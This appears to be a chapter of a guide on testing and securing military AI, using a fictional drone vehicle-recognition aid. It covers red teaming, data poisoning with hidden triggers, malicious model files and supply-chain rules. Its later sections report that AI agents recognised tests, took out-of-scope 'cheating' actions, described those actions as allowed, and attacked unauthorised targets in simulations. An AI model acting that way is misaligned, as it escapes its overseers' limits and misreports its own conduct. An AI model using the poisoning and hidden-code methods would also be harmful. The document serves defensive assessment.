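A *performance test* runs the model on footage that represents normal use and counts the errors. For the aid, the footage shows vehicles filmed on flights that the supplier did not use in training, in the mix of weather the unit expects. The test estimates the everyday miss rate, and its accuracy depends on how closely the mix matches real use. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

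In a *stress test*, testers deliberately go beyond normal conditions. They thicken the haze, chill the onboard computer or delay the radio link until something fails. They learn where the aid stops being useful, but they need weather records to find out how often the unit will fly in haze that thick.

In a *penetration test*, authorised specialists try to break into the computers and networks. If they get from a supplier's inbox to the folder of finished models in four days, a route exists and somebody should close it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these specialists found no way in with the tools and time they had.

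In *AI red teaming*, authorised people try to make an AI system fail, using painted patterns, hidden instructions or any other method the rules allow. People use the term loosely, and some red teams only type prompts into a chatbot. An assessor reading a red team's findings should ask what the team attacked, what access it had and how many times it tried.

A *field trial under simulated attack* puts the drone, radio, analyst and a patrol on a training area, with a red team playing the enemy. It comes closest to real use because everything has to work together. It is expensive, so there are usually few runs, which leaves a lot of uncertainty.

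### No failures in 300 flights

The register's estimate is 1.5 silent crashes a year, or 0.375% of the unit's flights at about 400 flights a year. A test team flies the aid 300 times, counting a failure whenever the model stops and the analyst does not notice, and records no failures.

A system can complete 300 flights without a failure and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of 300 clean flights is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the clean record would be surprising if the true rate were above about 1%. Statisticians call 0.99% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of flights gives a good approximation of it, here 1%.

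A failure rate of 1%, the test's upper bound, would mean four silent crashes a year, well above the register's estimate of 1.5. The test has therefore ruled out a very unreliable aid but has not confirmed the estimate. If the estimate is exactly right, there is a 32% chance of seeing no failures in 300 flights. Lowering the upper bound to 0.375%, the rate that matches the estimate, would take about 800 flights without a failure, or two years of flying. Counting failures is impractical for events as rare as the poisoned labels, whose estimated frequency in the register is once in 50 years.

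The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the team made its 300 flights on 30 days, ten a day, and the model crashes when the computer overheats. All ten flights on a cool day might then pass because the computer didn't overheat. In the worst case, the team has only 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Three hundred frames from one video would be even less independent than these flights.

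The bound covers only conditions like those tested. If the team flew in spring, but a tenth of real flights are in hard frost, where the model fails silently one time in five, the overall rate could be 2.9% even though the spring result was correct. The analyst's attention is also a test condition, because she will watch the blinking light more closely if she knows that the team is waiting for a crash than she does on a quiet night in November.

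### Twelve successes in 60 tries

The assessor estimated in the register that painted trucks would succeed 0.5 times a year. The assessor assumed five attempts a year, a pattern that fools the aid one time in five, and an analyst who catches half of those trucks in the unmarked video. Each attempt would then have a 10% chance of success.

A red team drives painted trucks under the drone 60 times, spread over ordinary shifts, without telling the analyst which flights are tests. On 12 occasions nobody reports the truck. The measured success rate is 20%, but another 60 tries would probably give a somewhat different number. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, where s is the measured rate, n the number of tries and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

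(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With s = 0.2 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. The old assumption of 10% lies just outside it. The entry in the register changes as follows, with the loss per success still at $3 million:

| | Before the test | Low end | Measured rate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 10% | 12% | 20% | 32% |
| Successes a year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
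| Expected loss a year ($ million) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Painted trucks used to rank just below haze, which costs $1.6 million a year. They now rank above haze even at the low end of their estimated range. Their matrix score would still be 9 at the measured rate.

The red team's log is as useful as the total because it lets the unit check each estimate separately. The pattern fooled the aid on 14 of the 60 flights, close to the expected one in five, but the analyst caught only two of those 14 trucks. If her catch rate were one half, as estimated, the chance of her catching two or fewer would be below 1%. The weak point is therefore her check of the unmarked video, and the unit should improve that before paying the supplier to retrain the model.

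The figure of five attempts a year is still a guess. If the enemy tries only twice a year, the expected loss at the measured rate is $1.2 million, and haze ranks first again.

### Defence test programmes

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a programme called SABER to attack military AI under conditions closer to real operations. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) says that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The programme summary, DARPA's *SABER*, concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Some attacks have been tried outdoors with a printed sheet on a parked car, but nobody in those trials was hurrying, hiding or under fire, so they leave the risks in battle largely unknown.

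DARPA's SABER aims to build a standing red team and use it on ground and air systems that the armed forces could field within one to three years. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider the sensors together, because a pattern that fools a colour camera may not fool a thermal one. DARPA also plans to give the team different amounts of information about the target, to measure how much access matters.

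That last feature is worth copying. Two sets of trials, one where the red team has the model file and one where it does not, would replace the guesses in the earlier calculation about a stolen model. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also says nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks. DARPA's summary of SABER reports no results, so for now an assessor can use only its design.

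OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* describes a crowdsourced red-teaming exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran for the Pentagon. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They produced over 800 findings. An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty.

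Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) describes its findings as potential problems. Their number doesn't give a failure rate, because several people may have reported the same problem and the rate depends on how many conversations were tested. Eight hundred problems in 1,000 conversations would be alarming, but 800 in a million might not be. The exercise was better suited to discovering kinds of failure. A doctor can spot a dangerous omission in a summary that a software tester would overlook. Similarly, twenty imagery analysts would probably find faults in the drone aid that its developers had missed.

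Britain has tried a more structured method on AI agents that defend military networks. Dstl funded the project, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, from March 2022 to March 2025, according to the engineering company Frazer-Nash. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes the test blueprint that the defence company developed for Dstl. Evaluators cycle repeatedly through its six phases, gathering evidence and updating the main risks. Three companies built and trained the demonstration agents, which QinetiQ evaluated independently.

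The evaluators measured how far each agent helped the people using a simulated military communications network to meet four objectives, rather than only counting blocked attacks. They compared results with no attack and no defence, under attack, and with the agent trying to restore the network. They also ran the agent when nobody was attacking, to see whether it got in the way. Few security tests do this, although a defence that disconnects a healthy radio at the wrong moment can do as much harm as an intruder. The same check for the drone aid would measure how much later the analyst's reports arrive when she has to keep watching the unmarked video.

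The best agent then moved from the training simulation to a more realistic environment. QinetiQ reports that the two were configured differently, and thinks that more varied training could make future agents more robust. It gives no figures and has an interest in selling such tests, but its admission that the results did not fully carry over is more believable than a claim of success would have been. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which Dstl and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) funded under the same project, treats evaluation as a prerequisite for deployment, but its own methods still run on abstract simulations of networks.

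Janes' *UK develops test and evaluation capability for autonomous systems* describes how a consortium in Project Zeus, another British effort, built a synthetic copy of a live range in Wales, generated evidence in the copy, and then checked it outdoors. For the drone aid, this would mean simulating 10,000 passes in haze and flying perhaps 50 of them. If the simulated and real miss rates disagree on those 50, the other 9,950 simulated passes are little use as evidence.

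### An opponent who adapts

Suppose the red team's 60 tries used six patterns, ten times each. One pattern succeeded seven times, and the other five succeeded five times in total. The average is still 20%, which is right for an enemy who picks a pattern at random, but an enemy who practises first will use the pattern that succeeded most often. At that pattern's 70% success rate, the expected loss would be $10.5 million a year.

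That figure is probably too high, because the best of six patterns after ten tries each has usually had some luck. The red team should fly that pattern again and count only the new runs. But the average across all six is too low for a competent enemy, and a test report that gives only the average will mislead its readers.

A persistent attacker nearly always gets through some defences, so a success rate is not very informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how long it takes to get through. The British government's technology department, DSIT, reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) that AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general way round a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold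 increase. An assessor can include those hours of skilled work in an attack tree as a measure of the effort an attack requires.

Attackers' tools also improve, sometimes quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of it, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for one model and 12 for the other. By the same reasoning as for the 300 clean flights, 12 successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at about 78%. A typical success with the newest model cost $168.

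Someone who had tested the network with Sol alone would have called it secure, but Astra then broke into the same unchanged network. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error made internal systems easier to reach than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

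The NCSC advises treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This advice is blunt but reasonable for estimates of how hard an intrusion is. If the drone aid's supplier passed a penetration test in 2025, the assessor should ask for a new one instead of copying the old result into the register.

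### A model that changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose the supplier retrains the aid on more hazy footage, and the new version finds 920 of 1,000 test vehicles where the old one found 900. It might find 50 that the old version missed and miss 30 that the old version found. If those 30 are all trucks beside walls, the aid has become worse at a task the analyst relied on it for, and she couldn't tell this from the improved total.

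The test team should therefore run both versions on the same footage and check each vehicle on which they disagree. It should also keep every scene that has caused a serious failure and rerun it after each update. If the update changed only the model's parameters, engineers may be able to argue that the software around it is as stable as before and that the 300 clean flights still count. If it changed how the model runs on the computer, the count of clean flights goes back to zero.

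### A model that recognises a test

A language model can sometimes tell a test from real use, which the drone aid cannot do in any useful sense. The model might behave better when it sees signs of a test, or worse because it treats nothing around it as real. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent in an isolated test environment that was meant to reveal little. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

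A model can also earn a good score through what AISI calls "cheating", meaning any out-of-scope or prohibited action it takes to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined attempted this at least sometimes in cyber tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of them. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much, because AISI found that even models that acknowledged such actions often described them as allowed. Testers need to read the record of what an agent did before they accept its score.

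### Out-of-scope attacks in simulation

In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models attack targets they aren't authorised to touch. It followed real incidents, including one in which agents in AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. The test gave each model a hard hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. To the model, earlier attempts appeared to have failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so its actions had no effect outside the simulation.

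The testers wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would try to insert malicious code into public software outside the permitted list. They switched off the cyber classifiers, OpenAI's filters for blocking such activity, to see what the model itself would do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The figure for GPT-5.5 is based on fewer scenarios. Some runs also ended before the model had finished trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

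The testers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary work. In the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing, Astra carried out the most serious kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the testers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. The Wilson formula gives a range of 3% to 19% for the lower figure, but repeated runs of the same ten scenarios are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

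In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as permission. An organisation that relies on an agent to ask before acting has to make sure a person answers.

These results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is in a simulation. Astra sometimes gave the artificial surroundings as a reason for attacking, and Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the rise from one model to the next. They remain concerned because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the flaws it claimed to see in the simulation did not exist. For example, it counted 63 characters in a 64-character code.

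*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, compares OpenAI's own test results for two models, Sol and Astra. In a honeypot, a situation built to tempt the model, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% with Sol to zero with Astra. In realistic work settings, Astra was better by a factor of only two or three. The post argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures but left the underlying tendency in place, and that little else could explain the pattern. The second claim is too strong, because Astra may recognise honeypots more often, or the two kinds of test may tempt it in different ways. OpenAI has since added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

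For a deployed system, AISI's figures are a reason not to assume that a commercial model will stay within its task just because it was told to or because the previous version did. But the figures cover a hacking exercise, not the drafting of reports, and they do not establish how often Astra would attack anything with OpenAI's safeguards on, so the assessor should not enter 29% in the drone unit's register.

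A unit can run a small test on its report-writing model. Testers give the model a report that lacks a patrol's position, put the position in a mailbox that the instructions place off limits, and keep the safeguards and permissions as they will be in service. They run the test 60 times, varying the report and where the position is hidden. If the model never opens the mailbox, the 95% upper bound on how often it would do so in similar situations is about 5%. If it opens the mailbox even once, the unit should remove its access, which is easier than running another 60 tests.

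## Checking suppliers, models and data

Test flights show how the finished drone aid performs, but they may never include the orange cross that makes it ignore a truck. They also don't show who could have planted that trigger. The assessor therefore has to check the companies and free downloads involved in building the aid.

In the fictional case, a chip maker supplies the processors. The model's supplier uses its own computers and others rented from a cloud service. It starts from an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it further on datasets of aerial images. A labelling firm draws the boxes on these images by hand. Free software libraries read the images and run the training. An integrator installs the model on the drone, and an update service sends new versions to the maintenance laptop.

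### The supply chain of the drone aid

| Link | What someone could tamper with | What can go wrong by accident | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The built-in software that starts and runs the chip | A new chip rounds numbers differently, and some scores change | Signed chip software, an authorised dealer, tests on the same chip |
| Cloud service | Stored footage, training jobs, administrator accounts | A wrong setting makes the footage public | An independent audit, access logs, the location of the data |
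| Open-weight model | The parameters, or code inside the file | Its makers used few images taken from above | The exact version, the publisher's hash, a description of the training data |
| Datasets | Images and labels, before or after publication | All the footage dates from summer | Source, date and camera for each flight, and a record of changes |
| Labelling firm | The labels | Tired staff miss small vehicles | Staff vetting, and the error rate that a second person found |
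| Software libraries | A release, or a fake package with a similar name | A new release resizes images differently | Exact versions, and a list of known flaws |
| Integrator | The model file, settings and passwords | Someone enters the wrong threshold | An installation log and an acceptance test |
| Update service | Any new version, or the key that signs it | Some drones keep the old version | A signature, a list of changes, a way to go back |

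Accidental changes can be as hard to trace as tampering. Suppose a new release of an image library shrinks each frame by a slightly different method, which makes a distant truck a little blurrier. Although nobody at the supplier has changed the model, the truck's score drops from 0.52 to 0.48, and the detector, which has a threshold of 0.5, no longer draws a box around it.

Assessors can check some of this evidence themselves, such as a hash or a test result. For the rest, such as staff vetting, they have to rely on documents from a supplier that wants the contract, unless they send an auditor.

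In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, pairs most of these risks with a question for organisations to answer. One question is how an organisation verifies that nobody has compromised a saved model. The guidance also describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, so that people who installed it also unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Checking for misspelt names would not have helped the victims, because they had chosen the right library.

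### Mapping suppliers and ranking components

The contract for the aid names one company, the first-tier supplier. To map the supply chain, the assessor asks that company who supplies it, then asks those firms the same question. In the fictional case, she learns that the labelling firm gives its night work to a subcontractor whose staff nobody has vetted.

A questionnaire will miss free software and downloaded models because nobody sold them, so she needs a list of these from the supplier's own computers. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises asking about AI features that vendors add to existing systems. For example, an update to the integrator's maintenance software could affect the aid by adding a chatbot that sends error logs to another company.

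The map of suppliers could grow indefinitely, since every chip maker has suppliers of its own. A practical rule is to stop following a branch when the part cannot affect the mission, or when the assessor can check the part itself well enough that it doesn't matter who made it.

Pentagon policy on trusted systems, chiefly Instruction 5200.44, similarly requires programmes to identify the functions on which a mission depends, trace them to particular components, and concentrate supplier checks there. Programmes can also ask the Defense Intelligence Agency about threats connected with a critical supplier. They commonly sort components into four levels, from those whose failure would end the mission to those whose failure would barely affect it. This practice developed around chips and code, so a team may have to add datasets and labels to its list of components.

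A component's price is a poor guide to its ranking. Suppose the unit's chips cost $400,000 and the labelling cost $30,000. The labels still belong in the top level, because a dishonest labeller can hide trucks from every drone in the fleet. The library that draws the boxes' coloured outlines also belongs near the top if it runs with permission to change any file on the drone, even though it looks trivial. The assessor should therefore ask what an enemy could do through each component, as well as what the component is for.

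### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where something came from and who has changed it since. For an aerial training image, it covers the flight, the camera, the labeller and every later edit. The assessor can choose 20 images at random and ask the supplier to trace each one back to the original video. If the supplier can trace only 13, the records for the rest of the dataset are probably no better.

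Choosing reputable sources reduces the risk, but the Australian Signals Directorate advises treating everything from the web as untrusted. Tools that record every change to a dataset from its creation are still in development. The directorate also cites research from 2025 in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. That figure is hard to interpret because the same guidance describes poisoning as hard to detect. Some victims will not know they were attacked, and other organisations may have mistaken bad data for an attack.

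Checking a random sample of labels can turn up errors without revealing that they are sabotage. Suppose a set of 50,000 images includes 500 of trucks marked with orange crosses, and a saboteur has labelled those trucks as background. If a second person checks 200 images at random, she has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 500. But a single mislabelled truck looks like carelessness, and she will probably correct it without looking for others.

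Training more than one model gives a better check. The Australian guidance describes training models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and investigating where they disagree. Suppose two firms each label half of the aid's images, and the saboteur works for one of them. The supplier trains a model on the other firm's half and runs it on the half labelled by the saboteur's firm. The model finds 450 of the 500 hidden trucks and disagrees with the labels on 600 other images, mostly because of haystacks and honest mistakes. Anyone who looks through those 1,050 images will see an orange cross in more than two out of five.

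This works because the training set still contains the poisoned images, which carry the trigger. Comparing the same models on ordinary test footage, which lacks the trigger, would not reveal the poisoning. The method also fails if the enemy has someone in both firms, or if the open-weight model itself was poisoned, because the supplier may never have seen the images used to train it.

### Hashes and signatures

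A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the digital fingerprint mentioned in the earlier examples. Changing a single parameter in the model gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string when the function is a modern one such as SHA-256.

An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. The supplier should therefore send the hash by another route or sign the file. To sign it, the supplier combines the hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. But anyone who steals the private key can sign any file, and so can an employee whose job includes signing.

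A valid signature or matching fingerprint does not rule out poisoned training data. If a unit verifies a model file when it reaches the laptop but not when the drone starts up, somebody could swap the file in between.

### Malicious model files

Some common formats for saving models contain instructions as well as numbers. When a program loads the file, it carries out these instructions to rebuild the model. An attacker can add another instruction, such as one that fetches and runs a program from the internet. The attack happens when an engineer loads the file, before the model processes any images, and the model may work normally afterwards.

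The best defence is a file format that stores only the model's parameters, or a setting that makes the program load only the parameters. The Australian Signals Directorate finds these methods rarely have significant downsides. An assessor can require such a format in the contract and refuse files in any other.

Scanners look for suspicious instructions in the older formats, much as antivirus software does. They are worth running, but they miss some malicious files. According to 2025 research cited in the Australian guidance, people continue to upload malicious model files to popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. The guidance adds that more security tools are becoming available, but that it can be hard to verify how well they work.

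Attackers can also hide a program in the parameters. Suppose the aid's model has 25 million parameters of 32 bits each. Overwriting the last eight bits of every parameter makes room for 25 megabytes of hidden code and changes each value by at most about 0.003%, too little to affect many boxes. The code does nothing until some other program extracts and runs it, so the attacker also needs access to another part of the system.

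Storing each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32 would destroy this hidden code, because it discards the last bits. The Australian Signals Directorate lists this kind of compression among its remedies, along with removing unimportant parameters and training the model a little further, but warns that performance often suffers. The altered file no longer matches the supplier's hash. The unit has to test it again, compute a new hash and record who made the change.

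### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the software, models and datasets used to build a system. It is most obviously useful when someone announces a flaw in a software library, because a unit can search the lists for its AI systems to find the affected version instead of asking suppliers and waiting for a reply.

Inventories for ordinary software are well established. The Australian guidance describes those for AI as still emerging, so two suppliers may send quite different lists. For the drone aid, the entries might look like this:

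| Part | Entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Version 3.1, publisher, hash | Which images its makers used |
| Public dataset | 30,000 images, source, download date | Whether anyone altered them before publication |
| Supplier's footage | 20,000 images from 85 flights | Whether any of the flights crossed snow |
| Labels | Firm, batch, date | Whether every labeller was honest |
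| Image library | Version 2.3 | Flaws that nobody has discovered yet |
| Finished model | Hash, signature, training date | Whether it has a hidden trigger |

The last row is the most serious gap. If the labeller's sabotage succeeded, the aid would ignore any truck with an orange cross, yet every entry in the list would be true, the signature would be valid and the scanner would correctly find no malicious code. The trigger would be in the ordinary parameters that detect vehicles, spread across too many of them for any inspector to locate it.

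The list does help after someone discovers the trigger. It shows which batch of labels the supplier used and which other models were trained on it. An organisation may then learn within an hour that three more of its systems need checking.

A supplier can also leave something out, by mistake or on purpose. *Reproducible builds* offer a partial check. The developer releases the components and instructions so that the buyer can rebuild the model and compare its hash with that of the supplied file. This would detect a file swapped after training. Trained models are difficult to reproduce exactly because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time and produce slightly different parameters. Even an exact rebuild would use the same poisoned labels and reproduce the trigger.

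### Contract terms and updates

The evidence in the supply chain table is much easier to get before the signature than after it. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests contract terms that restrict the use of the buyer's data for training, grant audit rights, separate the buyer's data in the cloud, set continuity requirements and divide responsibilities for security. For the drone aid, the assessor might add these:

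- The supplier announces any change of model, dataset, library or labelling firm before delivering the new version.
- It reports any intrusion into the training computers within 72 hours.
- It keeps the training data and labels for as long as the aid is in service, so that investigators can examine them.
- It puts the same duties on its subcontractors.

The last term often causes the most trouble. A cloud company with a million customers will not let one drone unit inspect its buildings, and will send a standard audit report instead. That is usually acceptable for cloud services, but a similar report from the labelling firm would be inadequate because the risk there comes from individual employees, whom the report may not mention.

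US civil buyers have begun to use similar terms for language models. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (Legal 500, 2026) describes a clause from the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, that took effect on 19 October 2026. Contractors must pass certain requirements down to subcontractors that handle government data and give notice of changes and incidents. Contractors remain responsible even if another company controls the model. The clause does not cover the image-recognition aid or Pentagon purchases in general, but a defence buyer could borrow its wording for the report-writing model.

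MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that, under recent Pentagon contract language, buyers of language models may ask about training, evaluations and safeguards to judge whether a model is truthful and ideologically neutral. A security team can ask to see the answers, but the questions were not designed to detect tampering.

The assessor repeats a shorter version of the checks each time the aid is updated. She compares the new bill of materials with the old one, verifies the signature, scans the files, and passes the model to the test team if anything that affects its output has changed. An hour may be enough if version 8 differs from version 7 only in the label text on the screen, but if a new firm labelled the data, she has to check provenance again.

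These checks don't work if a model changes without a new version number, which can happen when the developer hosts the model and the unit uses it over a network. The contract for the report-writing model should therefore specify an exact version and forbid the developer from replacing it without notice.

### American rules in force and on hold

The instruction on trusted systems is a general policy for important military systems. Several newer American rules deal with AI or suppliers' networks, and assessors need to know which ones they can rely on.

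Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year directs the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it acquires. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework will cover data poisoning, tampering and accidental exposure of data, and will apply to source code, model weights, training data and the software used in development. The Pentagon must write the framework into its acquisition rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI, after weighing the security benefits against slower development.

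The definition includes the drone aid, but Congress wants the framework to focus on highly capable systems, so a small image-recognition model may face lighter requirements than a large language model. The act requires an update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself. Until the Pentagon puts the framework into its acquisition rules and contracts, section 1513 places no duty on the aid's supplier.

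The framework is supposed to extend existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which is itself partly on hold. CMMC checks whether contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their computers. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the congressional watchdog, describes three levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
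|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for release | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, or an accredited outside assessor if the information is defence-related, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | The same 110 and 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

The CMMC scheme's contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025, beginning with self-assessments. The second phase would have brought in outside assessors a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* gives the effect on small businesses as the main reason.

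DWT's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers then had to remove outside assessments at levels 2 and 3 from current solicitations and existing contracts. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, on a congressional hearing of 18 November 2026, describes the second phase as still paused, with self-assessments and the underlying requirements still in place.

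Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has outlined short- and medium-term changes to CMMC. *CMMC Pause*, an account of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, lists options including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work under other schemes and a narrower restart of the second phase. The Pentagon has not approved them, so no contract should assume a date for the restart.

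Even in full operation, CMMC could only make it harder for an intruder to steal the aid's model with an engineer's password, and only if the model counts as controlled information. It would not check whether anyone had falsified the labels or whether the footage includes snow. Because a certificate is evidence about a company's computers, the assessor still has to examine the model and its data.

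The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" has been in force since 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that it requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The record goes into the evidence for the software, "analogous to the SBOM" (software bill of materials). A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety, and developers remain accountable for the code.

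Under this rule, if a programmer used a language model to write the aid's brightness adjustment, the record should name that model. But a supplier could argue that the rule doesn't cover the footage used to train the aid to recognise trucks, because the footage did not generate software in the usual sense. The assessor should therefore ask in the contract for records of both the language model and the training footage, rather than rely on the supplier to read the rule broadly.

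Harper reports that the instruction also bars developers from putting non-public Pentagon code or documentation into outside AI services without approval. For approved services, officials want contracts to guarantee that nobody will use government data or prompts to train outside models. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes proposals in the next defence authorisation bills for a similar rule on government data and for grants to small businesses seeking CMMC certification.

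Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that a separate Senate bill, covering the largest AI companies, would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill covers companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they or the developer of the model they use spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report their measures against theft and tampering, and notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of an acute national security risk. The supplier of the drone aid would almost certainly be too small to be covered.

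### Australian and British guidance

The Australian guidance of October 2025 covers models and data in more detail than CMMC does. It includes hidden triggers, malicious files and the limits of checksums, and links its risks to attacks on a NIST list where one applies. But it is general advice for any organisation and gives no thresholds for deciding when a supplier has done enough, so two assessors could use the same questions and reach opposite decisions about the labelling firm.

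Britain checks a supplier's security separately from its AI. Under the MOD's Defence Standard 05-138, each contract gets a cyber risk profile at one of four levels, and the supplier must meet the controls for that level. Subcontractors also have duties, which depend on the risk of their work. Like CMMC, the standard mainly concerns an organisation's security, so a company could meet it and still deliver a model that fails in hazy conditions.

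The British government's voluntary code on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, asks developers to publish hashes for the model components they share and to document where public training data came from. It also asks any organisation that chooses a poorly documented model to record why, and to evaluate the model again before using it. These steps supplement the record of each model's weaknesses that MOD's directive requires.

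For the drone aid, the British combination gives an assessor more to put in a contract, while the Australian questions are better for the conversation beforehand. Britain's written justification is particularly useful because the supplier probably cannot find out which images the makers of the open-weight model used. The supplier can at least explain why it chose that model anyway and how it tested it.

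### Strict checks and small firms

The first argument for outside assessors is companies' poor record when they assessed themselves. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently protect controlled information as their contracts required. GAO gives this finding as the origin of CMMC.

A recent case suggests that the problem persists. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations that, from January 2018 to October 2024, two aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, lacked required security plans and controls and submitted inaccurate assessments. The allegations are not findings, and the government did not identify a particular cyber attack. If they are accurate, an outside assessor who asked for the security plans might have discovered years earlier that they were missing.

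The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, defends a system led by private companies as "the converse of bureaucracy". It has an interest in keeping that system, but it also supports reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

Contractors mostly object to the cost. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and roughly three-quarters of them are small. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* quotes the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, on costs for certification "approaching as much as $600,000" for an individual company. The other published figures are much lower:

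| Cost | Source of the figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 to $117,768 | Pentagon estimate, in GAO | The assessment alone, depending on its type |
| Just under $200,000 | Quote to a company of five people, in MeriTalk | Preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs |
| Up to nearly $600,000 | Small Business Administration | One company's costs to obtain certification |

These figures include different costs, so they conflict less than they seem to. The quote is almost $40,000 per employee, but some of that money would buy protection that the contract already required. Suspending the assessment removes that cost only if the company had planned not to do the work. Hive Systems, again relaying Federal News Network, reports that contractors who wrote to the Pentagon often complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, as well as assessors' fees.

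There may also be too few assessors. The Coalition (2026), a contractors' trade group, argues that the shortage raises the price of certification. GAO warned in March 2026, four months before the suspension, that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage.

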